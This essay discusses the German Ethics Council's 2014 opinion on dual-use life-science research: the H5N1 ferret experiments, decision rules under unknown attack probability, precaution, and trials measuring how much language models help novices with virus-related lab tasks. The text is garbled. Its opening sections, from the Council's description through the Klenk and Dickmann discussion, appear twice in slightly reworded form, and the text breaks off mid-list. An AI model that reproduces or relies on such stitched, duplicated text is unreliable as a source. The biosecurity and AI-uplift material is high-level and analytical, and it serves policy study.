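# The German Ethics Council's 2014 opinion on biosecurity and what it implies for catastrophic AI risk

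## The Ethics Council and the bird-flu experiments that led to its opinion

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body that advises the German government and federal parliament (Bundestag) on ethical questions in science and medicine. Experiments with bird flu prompted its May 2014 opinion on life-science research whose results others could misuse to kill large numbers of people. The Council called for a national code of conduct and a review commission established by law, without knowing how likely an attack was. People who worry about catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same uncertainty, so the opinion has some value as a precedent.

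### An adviser without powers

The federal government set up a first National Ethics Council in 2001. The present Council succeeded it and constituted itself on 11 April 2008, according to the University of Erfurt. It works under a statute of July 2007, the Ethics Council Act, which the German Ethics Council (2007) publishes in English translation. The Act provides for 26 members from the sciences, medicine, theology, philosophy, ethics, the social sciences, economics and law. The Bundestag proposes half of them and the government the other half. The President of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, and they can serve a second term. Nobody who sits in a federal or state parliament or government may belong. (The Council that took office in October 2024 had only 25 members, as the German Ethics Council (2024) reported, because the Bundestag had voted down the nominee of one party, the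 AfD.)

The Council deals with questions of ethics, society, science, medicine and law that arise from research and development, "in particular in the field of the life sciences". The words "in particular" allow for other fields. The Council picks its own topics or takes requests from the Bundestag and the government, and it sends its opinions to both before publishing them.

The Ethics Council can only publish its reasoning and make recommendations. It cannot forbid an experiment, license a laboratory or bind a minister. Members who dissent while an opinion is being prepared have a legal right to include their view in the text, and some did so in 2014.

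### The ferret experiments and the pause

The bird-flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but the infection is often fatal. People who catch it have usually had close contact with poultry or contaminated surroundings. Virologists worried that the virus might one day spread through the air from person to person, as ordinary human flu does. Two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which fall ill with flu much as people do. The natural virus does not spread between ferrets this way. According to the German Ethics Council's opinion, *Biosecurity* (2014), the stated aim of the work is preparedness: if scientists know which changes make the virus more contagious, health authorities can look out for them in nature.

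The opinion dates the experiments to 2012, but that is when they were published. The virologist Hans-Dieter Klenk of Marburg gave a fuller chronology at a hearing in Berlin, the transcript of which the German Ethics Council published as *Biosicherheit* (2013). Fouchier had described his results to an audience of 1,200 in September 2011, and people left believing that he had made a very dangerous virus. Both manuscripts were by then with *Science* and *Nature*, which were having them checked for security. Press coverage began about two months later.

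The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, examined the manuscripts and recommended that the journals leave out important methods and data. This turned a specialist matter into a public argument about the freedom of research. The World Health Organization (WHO) then held a consultation and supported full publication, with misgivings. Some observers thought this result was a foregone conclusion, since most of the participants were public-health and influenza researchers and few were biosecurity experts. The US board also changed its mind and agreed to the publication of revised manuscripts, which came out in the summer of 2012.

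Influenza researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped this kind of work. Klenk recalled that they first planned a six-week break. It lasted from January 2012 to January 2013, while they discussed how to proceed and laboratories adjusted their safety conditions. Since then, Germany has allowed such experiments only in laboratories of the highest safety level. At the time of the hearing, the Netherlands allowed them one level lower, and the United States had not decided.

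Klenk and Petra Dickmann, a specialist in risk communication at the London School of Economics, both concluded that secrecy had only fed the rumours, because the virus turned out to be less dangerous than rumoured once everyone could read the papers. They may well be right about this case, but their conclusion is weak as a general rule. If the papers had confirmed the rumours, publication would have made dangerous knowledge available to everyone. An observation by the philosopher Torsten Wilholt of Hannover seems to me more useful, or at least more general. He pointed out that health officials needed the data to monitor the virus, so caution was a reason to publish as well as a reason to withhold.

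## The Ethics Council and the bird-flu experiments that led to its opinion

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body that advises Germany's government and its federal parliament, the Bundestag, on ethical questions in science and medicine. In May 2014, after experiments with bird flu raised concern, it published an opinion on life-science research whose results others could misuse to kill large numbers of people. The Council called for a national code of conduct and a review commission established by law, and had to argue for both without knowing how likely an attack was. People who worry about catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position, so the opinion has some value as a precedent.

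### An adviser without powers

The federal government set up a first National Ethics Council in 2001. The present Council succeeded it and constituted itself on 11 April 2008, according to the University of Erfurt. It works under a statute of July 2007, the Ethics Council Act, which the German Ethics Council (2007) publishes in English translation. The Act provides for 26 members from the sciences, medicine, theology, philosophy, ethics, the social sciences, economics and law. The Bundestag proposes half of them and the government the other half. The President of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, and they can serve a second term. Nobody who sits in a federal or state parliament or government may belong. (The Council that took office in October 2024 had only 25 members, as the German Ethics Council (2024) reported, because the Bundestag had rejected the nominee of one party, the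 AfD.)

The Council deals with questions of ethics, society, science, medicine and law that arise from research and development, "in particular in the field of the life sciences". The words "in particular" allow it to consider other fields too. The Council picks its own topics or takes requests from the Bundestag and the government, and sends its opinions to both before publishing them.

The Council can reason in public and make recommendations, but it cannot forbid an experiment, license a laboratory or bind a minister. Members who dissent during the drafting have a legal right to include their view in the text, and some did so in 2014.

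### The ferret experiments and the pause

The bird-flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, and those infected have usually had close contact with poultry or contaminated surroundings. The infection is often fatal. Virologists feared that the virus might one day spread through the air from person to person, as ordinary human flu does. Two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which fall ill with flu much as people do. The natural virus does not spread between ferrets this way. The German Ethics Council's 2014 opinion, *Biosecurity*, describes the aim of the work as preparing for similar changes that might occur in nature.

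The opinion dates the experiments to 2012, the year they were published. The virologist Hans-Dieter Klenk of Marburg gave a fuller chronology at a hearing in Berlin, transcribed in the German Ethics Council's *Biosicherheit* (2013). Fouchier had described his results to an audience of 1,200 in September 2011, and people left believing that he had made a very dangerous virus. By then, both teams' manuscripts were already at *Science* and *Nature*, undergoing security checks. The press noticed about two months later.

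The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US advisory committee, reviewed the manuscripts and recommended withholding important methods and data. This turned a specialist matter into a public argument about the freedom of research. The World Health Organization (WHO) then held a consultation, which favoured complete publication, though with misgivings. Some observers thought the result was predetermined because the meeting included many public-health and influenza researchers but few biosecurity experts. The US board then changed its position and agreed to publication in revised form. The papers came out in the summer of 2012.

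Influenza researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped this work. Klenk recalled that they first planned a six-week break. It lasted from January 2012 to January 2013, while they discussed how to proceed. Early in 2013, Germany restricted such experiments to laboratories with the highest safety level. The Netherlands allowed them one level lower, and the United States had not yet decided.

Klenk and Petra Dickmann, a specialist in risk communication at the London School of Economics, both concluded that the attempt at secrecy had mostly fed rumours, since the published papers showed the virus to be less dangerous than rumoured. They may well be right about this case, but their conclusion makes a weak general rule, because if the papers had confirmed the rumours, publication would have spread dangerous knowledge. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt of Hannover pointed to a different difficulty.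 Health officials needed the data to monitor the virus in nature, so there were safety reasons both for and against publishing.

By the time the US board saw the manuscripts, the altered viruses already existed and a lecture audience had heard about them, so the only thing left to decide was how much to print. The pause did not settle the dispute. Researchers soon proposed similar work on another bird-flu virus, H7N9, while critics objected that nobody had yet adequately analyzed the risks and benefits.

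### Biosafety, biosecurity and research "of concern"

German uses one word, *Biosicherheit*, for both biosafety and biosecurity, so the German Ethics Council first had to distinguish them. Biosafety is protection against unintended harm, and the Council's example is the accidental release of a microorganism from a laboratory. Binding rules on laboratory and occupational safety already covered that risk. Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse, such as terrorism. It extends to information, because someone might misuse published plans and methods for reconstructing a dangerous agent. Since information spreads easily, the Council wanted researchers to consider misuse when they plan a project, not only when they publish.

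Biosafety and biosecurity measures often support each other. Access controls that prevent accidents also keep thieves out. But the two can conflict, because when someone withholds findings for biosecurity, others can't use them to plan for biosafety.

Research is "dual use" if its results can serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes, which is true of a great deal of biology. Dickmann compared modern biomedicine to a box of Lego, whose bricks can be used to build an ambulance or a tank. The Council therefore concentrated on a much smaller class, dual use research of concern (DURC). It adopted the US board's definition of DURC as life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to damage public health and safety, the environment or other important legal interests. In *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung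 der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“*, the Council's chair, Christiane Woopen (2014), gave the example of someone deliberately releasing germs that pass easily between people and cause a deadly, untreatable disease.

The H5N1 experiments had precedents. In 2005 US researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed up to 50 million people by some estimates, to learn what had made it so lethal. In 2001 an Australian team trying to curb a plague of rodents modified a mousepox virus and found, to its surprise, that the altered virus killed mice that were immune to the original. Volker Beck, a security consultant who had worked on these questions for 25 years, told the German Ethics Council that Germany should have started its debate then.

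The mousepox case is a problem for the definition of DURC. If DURC is work whose danger one can reasonably expect, an experiment whose danger comes as a surprise does not count as DURC when it begins. Thomas Heinemann, a Council member, raised this at the hearing. He asked whether every experiment with microorganisms would then have to be checked, and whether there were any standard criteria for doing so. Klenk replied that he knew of no such criteria.

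This bears on the best-known number in the opinion, the estimate that Germany has fewer than ten DURC projects a year. The Council extrapolated it from a US count. The National Institutes of Health had reviewed projects under a 2012 US policy and classified ten of them as DURC. The United States spends more on research than any other country, so the Council assumed that Germany must have fewer. This is a weak basis for the estimate, because nobody counted German projects and the Council turned the result of a single review in another country into an annual rate. The estimate also depends on the American reviewers having found everything. It is probably good enough as a rough order of magnitude, and it matters because a commission can look at a handful of projects one by one. But it includes only the projects that remain at the end of a search, and somebody would surely have to screen many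 more to find them.

### The government's question and the hearing

In July 2012 the federal government commissioned the Council to write an opinion on biosecurity and the freedom of research. According to the opinion, the government asked whether the legal framework and the codes of conduct in science and the private sector were suitable and sufficient, and whether they formed an adequate basis for dealing with applications for research funding. When Woopen opened the hearing in 2013, she added that the rules should also guarantee enough freedom of research. At the press conference in 2014, she mentioned only the codes, and whether they sufficed for funding decisions and for handling sensitive results. In all three versions, the government wanted to know whether the existing rules were good enough, and did not request a verdict on the H5N1 experiments or a new authority.

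The international lawyer Silja Vöneky, a Council member, led the working group that prepared the text. She described possible gaps in the rules at the hearing, while granting that people disputed whether they were gaps. Scientists had no duty to report a risk of misuse, and no general duty to consider dual-use dangers in the life sciences or to keep such risks small. She also noted that the state's duty to protect health might call for more research on dangerous agents, or for refusing to fund some of it.

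Nine experts spoke at the hearing on 25 April 2013. They disagreed most about whether science could regulate itself. Elisabeth Knust, vice-president of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, thought that the DFG's checks on applications already worked. Peer Stähler, speaking for an association of companies that make DNA to order, reported that about thirteen firms, which accounted for over 90 per cent of world production, followed a voluntary code. He called the danger in his field a *Scheinriese*, a giant that only looks big from a distance. The FBI had trained agents in every US state to take calls about suspicious orders, and only one order had needed clarification.

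Christof Potthof of the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a campaigning group, answered that codes were only better than nothing and that he wanted binding law. Wilholt's argument was stronger because it holds even if researchers are careful. Their careers, loyalty to colleagues and belief in the field nearly always give them reasons to let a project go ahead, and it would take superhuman selflessness never to give way to these pressures. Stähler's figures do not really rebut this argument. A very young industry would probably have a few uneventful years whether the risk of a rare attack was negligible or just small.

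They disagreed just as much about who should decide if the scientists did not. Wilholt proposed a new commission, independent of government, that would give people from outside science a say. Knust preferred the Central Committee on Biological Safety, an existing statutory body that had just moved the flu experiments into the highest safety class. Potthof thought that committee was already overloaded. The sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele remembered that environmental representatives on it had grown frustrated because they could rule on laboratory safety but were never allowed to ask whether anyone needed the research. He expected the same frustration on a dual-use commission. The constitutional lawyer Thomas Würtenberger would accept such bodies as long as courts could review their decisions. He had seen applicants take projects to northern Germany and get them approved there when the ethics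 committee in Freiburg would have rejected them. That is a fair argument for a single central commission, although he did not draw that conclusion.

The speakers at the hearing agreed more about publication. Klenk and Dickmann rejected bans, Würtenberger could justify only temporary ones, and Wilholt would not rule them out as a last resort. In its press release on the hearing, the German Ethics Council (2013) wrote that Klenk considered a ban on research and publication unacceptable, but what he told the Council was less absolute. He wanted someone to decide before a project started whether it was too dangerous, and to stop it if so. Otherwise the work should go ahead and the results should be open. Klenk was the most determined defender of the H5N1 studies at the hearing, but he conceded that some research should not begin, and described an experiment on Ebola and Marburg viruses that he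 would not accept.

On 7 May 2014 Woopen presented the finished opinion to two federal ministers, Johanna Wanka (research) and Hermann Gröhe (health). The council's answer to the government's question was, in effect, no. The German Ethics Council (2014) announced that many instruments existed, but that Germany also needed more awareness among scientists and new legal rules.

The German case is evidence that a general ethics council can take up a question about mass death. The council's theologians, doctors, lawyers and philosophers had a remit covering most of science, and they treated a risk to very large numbers of people as an ethical and legal problem like others they had handled. This matters for AI because people often split that debate into two camps, with AI ethics working on harms that systems do now, such as discrimination, and AI safety working on catastrophes that have not happened.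 The split is crude, and plenty of people belong to both camps, but it suggests that catastrophic risk is not a matter for an ethics council. The German council worked under fairly favourable conditions, since it expected only a few projects a year and the researchers had already halted the most disputed ones themselves. AI may meet neither condition, so it is unclear whether a similar body could do as much there.

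## How the Council reasoned about an attack whose probability is unknown

The standard way to quantify a risk is to multiply the damage by its probability. To take invented figures, if a laboratory accident would kill 50 people, and experience suggests one such accident in every 10,000 years of operation, the risk is 0.005 deaths a year. A safety officer can compare that number with other risks, or use it to decide whether a better airlock is worth the money. The German Ethics Council accepted this method for biosafety, because practical experience and simulations let people estimate both the damage and the probability.

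The Council thought the damage from deliberate misuse was often no harder to estimate than the damage from an accident, since the result is the same whether a careless researcher or a terrorist releases a germ. But it argued that nobody can estimate the probability of deliberate misuse. Attackers are either irrational, so their past behaviour is a poor guide, or they plan carefully and will avoid whatever earlier attacks have taught people to expect. There have also been very few attacks. The Council mentions those by the Rajneesh sect in the United States in 1984 and the Aum Shinrikyo sect in Japan in 1995, and the American anthrax attacks of 2001.

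The small number of cases is the best of these reasons. Criminologists can estimate murder rates without knowing whether murderers are rational, because they have plenty of murders to count. Three attacks in thirty years are hardly enough for a rate, and none of the three involved a virus that researchers had altered. The point about careful planning also has some merit, since attackers adapt to defences and a rate measured before a new rule may not hold after it. But the Council was probably too confident about the damage. An attacker, unlike a careless researcher, can choose the time and place of a release, so intention affects the amount of harm as well as its likelihood.

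Where people do have numbers, the Council wanted them to compare risks consistently. It borrowed the principle of pragmatic coherence, which the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann formulated in 1993. Under this principle, a rational person who accepts a risk in one activity should also accept another activity that has the same type of risk, an equal benefit and no more danger. For example, a town that tolerates a virus laboratory cannot consistently object to replacing it with one that is equally useful and less prone to accidents. The principle applies only to comparisons between options, so it doesn't entitle anyone to build a second laboratory next to the first.

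The principle uses the risks that people do accept, which social scientists can find out, to work out which risks they should accept. It does this by removing inconsistencies, but if the town was wrong to accept its first laboratory, being consistent would mean repeating the mistake with the next one.

The Council saw two limits to pragmatic coherence. Some dangers are ones that people may refuse under any circumstances, and some probabilities are too uncertain for any comparison. Both limits can apply to bioterrorism, so the Council reserved pragmatic coherence mainly for judging countermeasures, such as a vaccination campaign that harms a few of the people it is supposed to protect.

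### What an attacker would need

Having ruled out a number, the German Ethics Council still thought that people could say, to some extent, which kinds of misuse were more likely than others. It gave six main criteria:

- how hard it is to obtain the agent, or to produce enough of it
- whether vaccines or drugs work against it
- how complex the technology is
- whether the attackers have the scientific and practical knowledge
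- what kind of laboratory they need
- whether they can pay for the equipment and staff

A full assessment would also consider the size of the possible damage, international aspects and the political situation. The Council did not weight or score the criteria, and noted that some don't matter in every case. The answers also change over time. Vaccination had kept polio off the lists of likely weapons, but the disease reappeared in the Syrian civil war in 2013, among people who no longer had that protection.

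The criteria suit an outsider who has to acquire all these things. A virologist who turns to terrorism already has the knowledge, the laboratory and quite possibly the agent, so most of the criteria no longer distinguish likely from unlikely misuse. The Council knew this, and cited the 2001 anthrax attacks as proof that researchers can become perpetrators. But its reassuring remarks about the difficulty of the work apply to outsiders.

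Those remarks depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained only through long practice. (The English translation at one point defines it as knowledge that *is* conveyed through publishing, apparently because a "not" was dropped.) The Council's main example was the poliovirus that researchers made in 2002 from a synthetic genome. The researchers didn't follow the established protocols exactly, and succeeded only because years of experience had given them a feel for the work. The Council concluded that others without this knowledge would fail to repeat the experiment. More generally, it inferred that the more complicated a technology is, the less likely terrorists currently are to use it, and that they would probably fall back on natural agents and older weapons. The Council also cites international health and security experts who rated the danger from misused research as intermediate.

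A trend called de-skilling weakens this protection. As biologists develop standard components and simpler tools, people with less experience can do more complex work. The Council's example was an annual competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which student teams build biological systems from standard parts. The Council expected new technologies to pose threats in the medium to long term, but admitted that it was extremely difficult to forecast when de-skilling would significantly increase the danger. It therefore wanted some preventive measures even for research that didn't look especially risky at the time.

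### A trial with 153 novices

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could plausibly contribute to de-skilling, since a beginner can ask them about every step. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But good answers do not show that a model helps beginners do laboratory work, and until recently there was little evidence about whether LLMs did.

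*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks for five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 people had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

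Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The models made no detectable difference to this main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter to the models multiplying them by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

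Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

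The trial supports the Council's emphasis on tacit knowledge less than the low completion rates suggest. In the trial, 55 per cent of the internet group and 69 per cent of the AI group managed to grow living cells under sterile conditions, which is supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor. Participants had more trouble with a task that depended on technical information, where the models often gave them wrong answers. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was common, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could help beginners even if their manual skills do not improve.

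Some evidence still supports the Council. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work by watching it. AI also helps much more with tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of tasks that allowed the comparison, novices with LLMs also beat experts who had only the internet. The gap between computer and laboratory work may be similar for trained scientists. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

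The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. The nine who finished had therefore not shown that they could make a dangerous virus by themselves. The trial may also have been harder in some ways, because participants had only four hours a day and a fixed end date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a note by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. It also calls for studies of how much AI helps experts, which would be more relevant to the sophisticated attacks that the Council expected only from people with training. Earlier laboratory studies of novices had ten participants or fewer, so the trial by Hong and colleagues is probably the best evidence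 available, but no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have followed it.

The trial also prompted people to estimate the probability that the Council considered unquantifiable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. Their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the actual results and each other's forecasts.

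People can give a probability, but it is harder to say why anyone should trust it. Forecasters who have read each other's answers may agree without being right. In a survey that accompanied the trial, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times as many as did. Since they were that far off about an eight-week trial, their estimates for an outbreak deserve a good deal of caution, and such outbreaks happen too rarely for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. The Council should probably claim that people have no good way to check their estimates, rather than that they can't make any.

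### Three rules that do without probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. The German Ethics Council discussed three of them before settling on the precautionary principle. Its discussion included no figures, so the following example uses invented ones.

A ministry has to permit, permit with conditions, or refuse an experiment that would make a virus more contagious. The results would save lives if a natural pandemic came, but would lead to deaths if somebody misused them. Conditions reduce both the benefit and the harm. All figures are in thousands of lives, compared with refusing the experiment.

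| Decision | Natural pandemic | Misuse | Neither | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 900 | −600 | 0 | 100 | −600 | 600 |
| Permit with conditions | 500 | −250 | 0 | 83 | −250 | 400 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Under the Laplace criterion, the ministry treats the three cases as equally likely and chooses the highest average. It permits the experiment.

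The maximin criterion, which the Council traces to the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the decision whose worst result is least bad. At worst, permission could lead to 600,000 deaths and conditional permission to 250,000, so the criterion requires refusing permission.

The remaining rule comes from Leonard Savage. The Council calls it minimax, though its usual name is minimax regret. For each case, the ministry calculates its regret, which is how much worse its decision turns out than the best decision for that case. If it refuses and a pandemic comes, its regret is the 900,000 lives that permission would have saved. If it permits and somebody misuses the results, its regret is 600,000. Conditional permission leads to a regret of 400,000 in a pandemic (900,000 minus 500,000) and 250,000 after misuse. The rule is to choose the decision with the smallest maximum regret, so the ministry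 imposes conditions.

The same figures thus lead to three different decisions, so a ministry could pick its rule to suit the answer it wanted. Probabilities would be a better basis, and in this example rough ones would be enough. All three decisions come to zero if nothing happens, so the choice depends only on how likely a pandemic is compared with misuse. Permission has the best expected result if a pandemic is more than seven-eighths as likely as misuse, and refusal if it is less than half as likely. In between, conditions are best. A ministry confident that a pandemic was more likely than misuse would therefore know enough to choose permission. So an unknown probability may be less of an obstacle than the Council supposed. It is often just as hard to agree on the figures for lives saved, which the example assumes.

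The Council rejected the Laplace criterion because the probability of terrorist misuse practically can't be quantified. As it stands, this objection is strange, since the criterion is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The Council's comparison with a die suggests a better objection. A die's symmetry is a reason to think all six sides are equally likely, and there is no such symmetry between pandemics and terrorists. The result also depends on how one divides up the cases. If the ministry counts misuse by outsiders and misuse by researchers as two cases, with the same losses in each, the average for permission falls from a gain of 100,000 lives to a loss of 75,000. Under the criterion, the ministry should then no longer permit the experiment, even though the facts are the same.

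The Council objected that maximin gives paradoxical results when two actions could do similar harm but differ greatly in their benefits. Suppose one experiment could kill 250,000 people or save 500,000, and another could kill 249,000 and save nobody. Maximin favours the second, even though it has no benefit. But the Council didn't reject the rule entirely. It thought such risk aversion was justified where the consequences would otherwise be catastrophic, and that there was sometimes even a moral duty to refrain. This is a large concession, since the whole opinion is about catastrophic consequences. The Council added that the lack of information about likelihood made matters worse, but maximin doesn't use likelihoods.

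In a footnote, the Council also dismissed a modification of maximin by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Hurwicz scored each decision by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with more weight on the best result expressing more optimism. If the ministry gives the best result a weight of 40 per cent, conditional permission scores highest, at 50, and the other two decisions score zero. But with a weight of 30 per cent the ministry should refuse, and with 50 per cent it should permit without conditions. The decision therefore depends on the weight, as it would have depended on the missing probability, and there is no obvious way to choose the weight.

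The Council objects to minimax regret because people can't measure regret over lost lives and health the way they measure lost money. This matters less when all the figures are lives, as in the table. But the calculation still treats all deaths alike, and many people would regret a death from an experiment the ministry had approved more than a death from a natural pandemic it might have made less deadly. The Council doesn't mention a technical problem, which is that adding an option the ministry won't choose can change which of the other options the rule recommends. Suppose the ministry also considers permitting the experiment and publishing every detail at once, which would save 1,400,000 lives in a pandemic and cause 1,300,000 deaths if misused. The largest regret for conditional permission rises to 900,000, while for ordinary permission it stays at 600,000, so the rule now favors ordinary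 permission over conditional permission.

### Precaution, weak and strong

Under the precautionary principle, restrictions to prevent serious and irreversible damage can be justified even without a reliable scientific analysis of the risk. The German Ethics Council noted in its favour that German and international environmental law already contained it. The principle doesn't really compete with the other three rules, because it covers when a ministry may act before the evidence is complete and leaves open what the ministry should do. With Laplace, maximin or minimax regret, the ministry can derive a decision from a table of results.

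The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until somebody proves that society is safe enough. The ministry in the example would refuse the experiment unless the researchers showed that misuse was not a serious danger. That may well be impossible, for the same reason that nobody can show how likely misuse is. The Council worried that reversing the burden of proof in this way could stop a great deal of research that nobody had shown to be harmful.

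Under the weak version, the ministry should take protective measures when an activity threatens lives or the environment, but no one has to give up the activity because of the uncertainty alone. The Council quoted a well-known formulation of this kind from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the example, a ministry that follows this version could give permission with conditions, but hardly without any.

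The most demanding formulation the Council discussed comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published his "principle of responsibility" in 1979. Jonas was struck by the gap between people's technological power and their moral competence. In the Council's summary of his rule, one must not endanger humanity's continued existence, must avoid the greatest imaginable damage, and must not weigh that damage against any benefits.

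The prohibition on weighing makes some sense for human extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. It is much less convincing for a disaster that kills 600,000 people, if the experiment that makes it possible might also save 900,000. Even for extinction, the prohibition should apply only above some minimum level of plausibility, because with enough imagination one can get from almost anything to the end of humanity, including from a decision to do nothing. Jonas is also an awkward source of support for the Council. It observed in a footnote that he had used the maximin criterion, which it had just judged inadequate, and it then recommended weighing the risks of research against the benefits, which he forbade.

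In practice the Council built on the weak version. It turned the principle into a procedure, which it called risk provisioning, with four postulates.

The first puts the burden of argument on the state. In case of doubt, freedom is better than restriction, so the state may not forbid research merely because information is missing. It needs good grounds for thinking that the research could do harm, but it doesn't need scientific proof. Plausible grounds for expecting severe damage can justify reasonable restrictions.

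Second, society and the state have a duty to research the risks. Scientists should try to establish how likely and how large the damage would be, and should start early when a new field develops. The Council thought it contradictory to demand less risk while obstructing research into consequences. In dual-use research, however, reducing risk and studying it can conflict, because investigating a danger may create it. The H5N1 experiments, for example, were an attempt to find out how dangerous the virus could become.

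Under the third postulate, the state and the scientific community must guard against risks even when they can't prove them. They should monitor research, reduce its dangers and, in certain cases, prohibit it. The possibility of prohibition blurs the distinction between the weak and strong versions of precaution. The Council first associated bans on extremely risky research with the strong version, but it later concluded that the weak version could also justify measures including a ban. It is probably more useful to distinguish the versions by who bears the burden of justification. The state has to justify a ban under the weak version, while researchers have to justify an exception under the strong one. The members disagreed about who should bear this burden for the most dangerous projects.

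The fourth postulate is public dialogue. The Council thought that experts tend to favour technical considerations, and that people who may suffer the consequences should help to assess them. It answered the objection that the public doesn't know enough by pointing out that a lay person's lack of technical knowledge doesn't matter where no tried and tested method exists for assessing a risk. This is true of the probability of an attack, but less true of the damage and the scientific benefits, which experts usually know more about than other people.

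### The cost of refusing research

The main objection to precaution is that forbidding research can also kill people. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, says that experiments that make pathogens more contagious or more harmful are meant to improve pandemic preparedness, drugs and vaccines. A state that forbids such work may later lack a treatment or a way to detect an outbreak quickly. The German Ethics Council stated this objection itself and reported the reply of those who favour restrictions. They hold that a ban does such harm only if the research would certainly have added to the available responses, and that nobody can predict whether basic research would do so.

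This reply uses a double standard. The supporters of precaution want to restrict research because it *might* lead to a catastrophe, but they count the harm of a ban only if the research would *certainly* have helped. Even if the benefits of basic research are unpredictable, they shouldn't be set at zero. The Council was more even-handed earlier in the opinion, where it wrote that no reliable statistics exist for attacks or for the harm from not doing research, and that inaction is not automatically the better choice under uncertainty.

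The objection also shows that the table's baseline was arbitrary. Refusal looked perfectly safe because every figure was relative to refusal. Suppose instead that the ministry counts all deaths, and that a pandemic would kill 2,000,000 people if it refused. The pandemic would then kill 1,500,000 after conditional permission and 1,100,000 after permission, while the figures for misuse stay the same. The pandemic is now the worst result of each decision, so a ministry that follows maximin should permit the experiment. Laplace and minimax regret lead to the same decisions as before. So even maximin, the most cautious of the three rules, leads to refusal only if the ministry leaves out the deaths that research might have prevented.

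The Council could have given a better answer from its own account of what makes one course of action safer than another, in which it told people to prefer actions whose consequences they can predict, control and reverse. A refusal is usually easier to reverse than an experiment. The ministry can permit the work next year if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared or the benefits become clearer, but nobody can recall a published method. This argument for waiting treats the benefits as real. But a pandemic may come during the wait, and those deaths would be irreversible too. The argument is strongest when a safer experiment could provide most of the same knowledge, and weakest when scientists urgently need a particular result to deal with an outbreak.

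The Council said that one must decide how bad the possible damage has to be before applying the precautionary principle. If nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack, the size of the conceivable damage has to be the main justification for a restriction. But apart from extreme circumstances, the Council found no generally accepted ethical or legal criteria for how much damage is enough.

The Council gave no way to place cases between a pandemic that could kill millions, which is presumably extreme enough, and a germ that could make a few dozen people ill, which presumably isn't. It required good or plausible grounds, but didn't say how plausible the route from a research result to an attack has to be. In the example, the precautionary principle supports imposing conditions, but the ministry still doesn't know whether it may accept the 250,000 deaths that remain possible under them. Two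 people could accept everything the Council wrote about precaution and still disagree about that. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to AI also has to find a threshold.

Since there was no threshold to apply, the Council proposed a procedure. People disagree about the danger and which measures it justifies, so the Council wanted decisions to be made within an institutional framework, using transparent and rational criteria. Someone would have to decide for each project how much possible damage was too much.

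## The code of conduct and the review commission, step by step

Under the Council's scheme, researchers would first judge the danger of their own projects, and a new panel of experts, the DURC Commission, would then review the most dangerous ones. The German Ethics Council made five recommendations:

1. Universities and other institutions should teach biosecurity to students and laboratory staff, and scientists should discuss it with the public.
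2. Universities, research institutes and scientific societies should jointly write a national code of conduct, which all relevant public and private research institutions should adopt.
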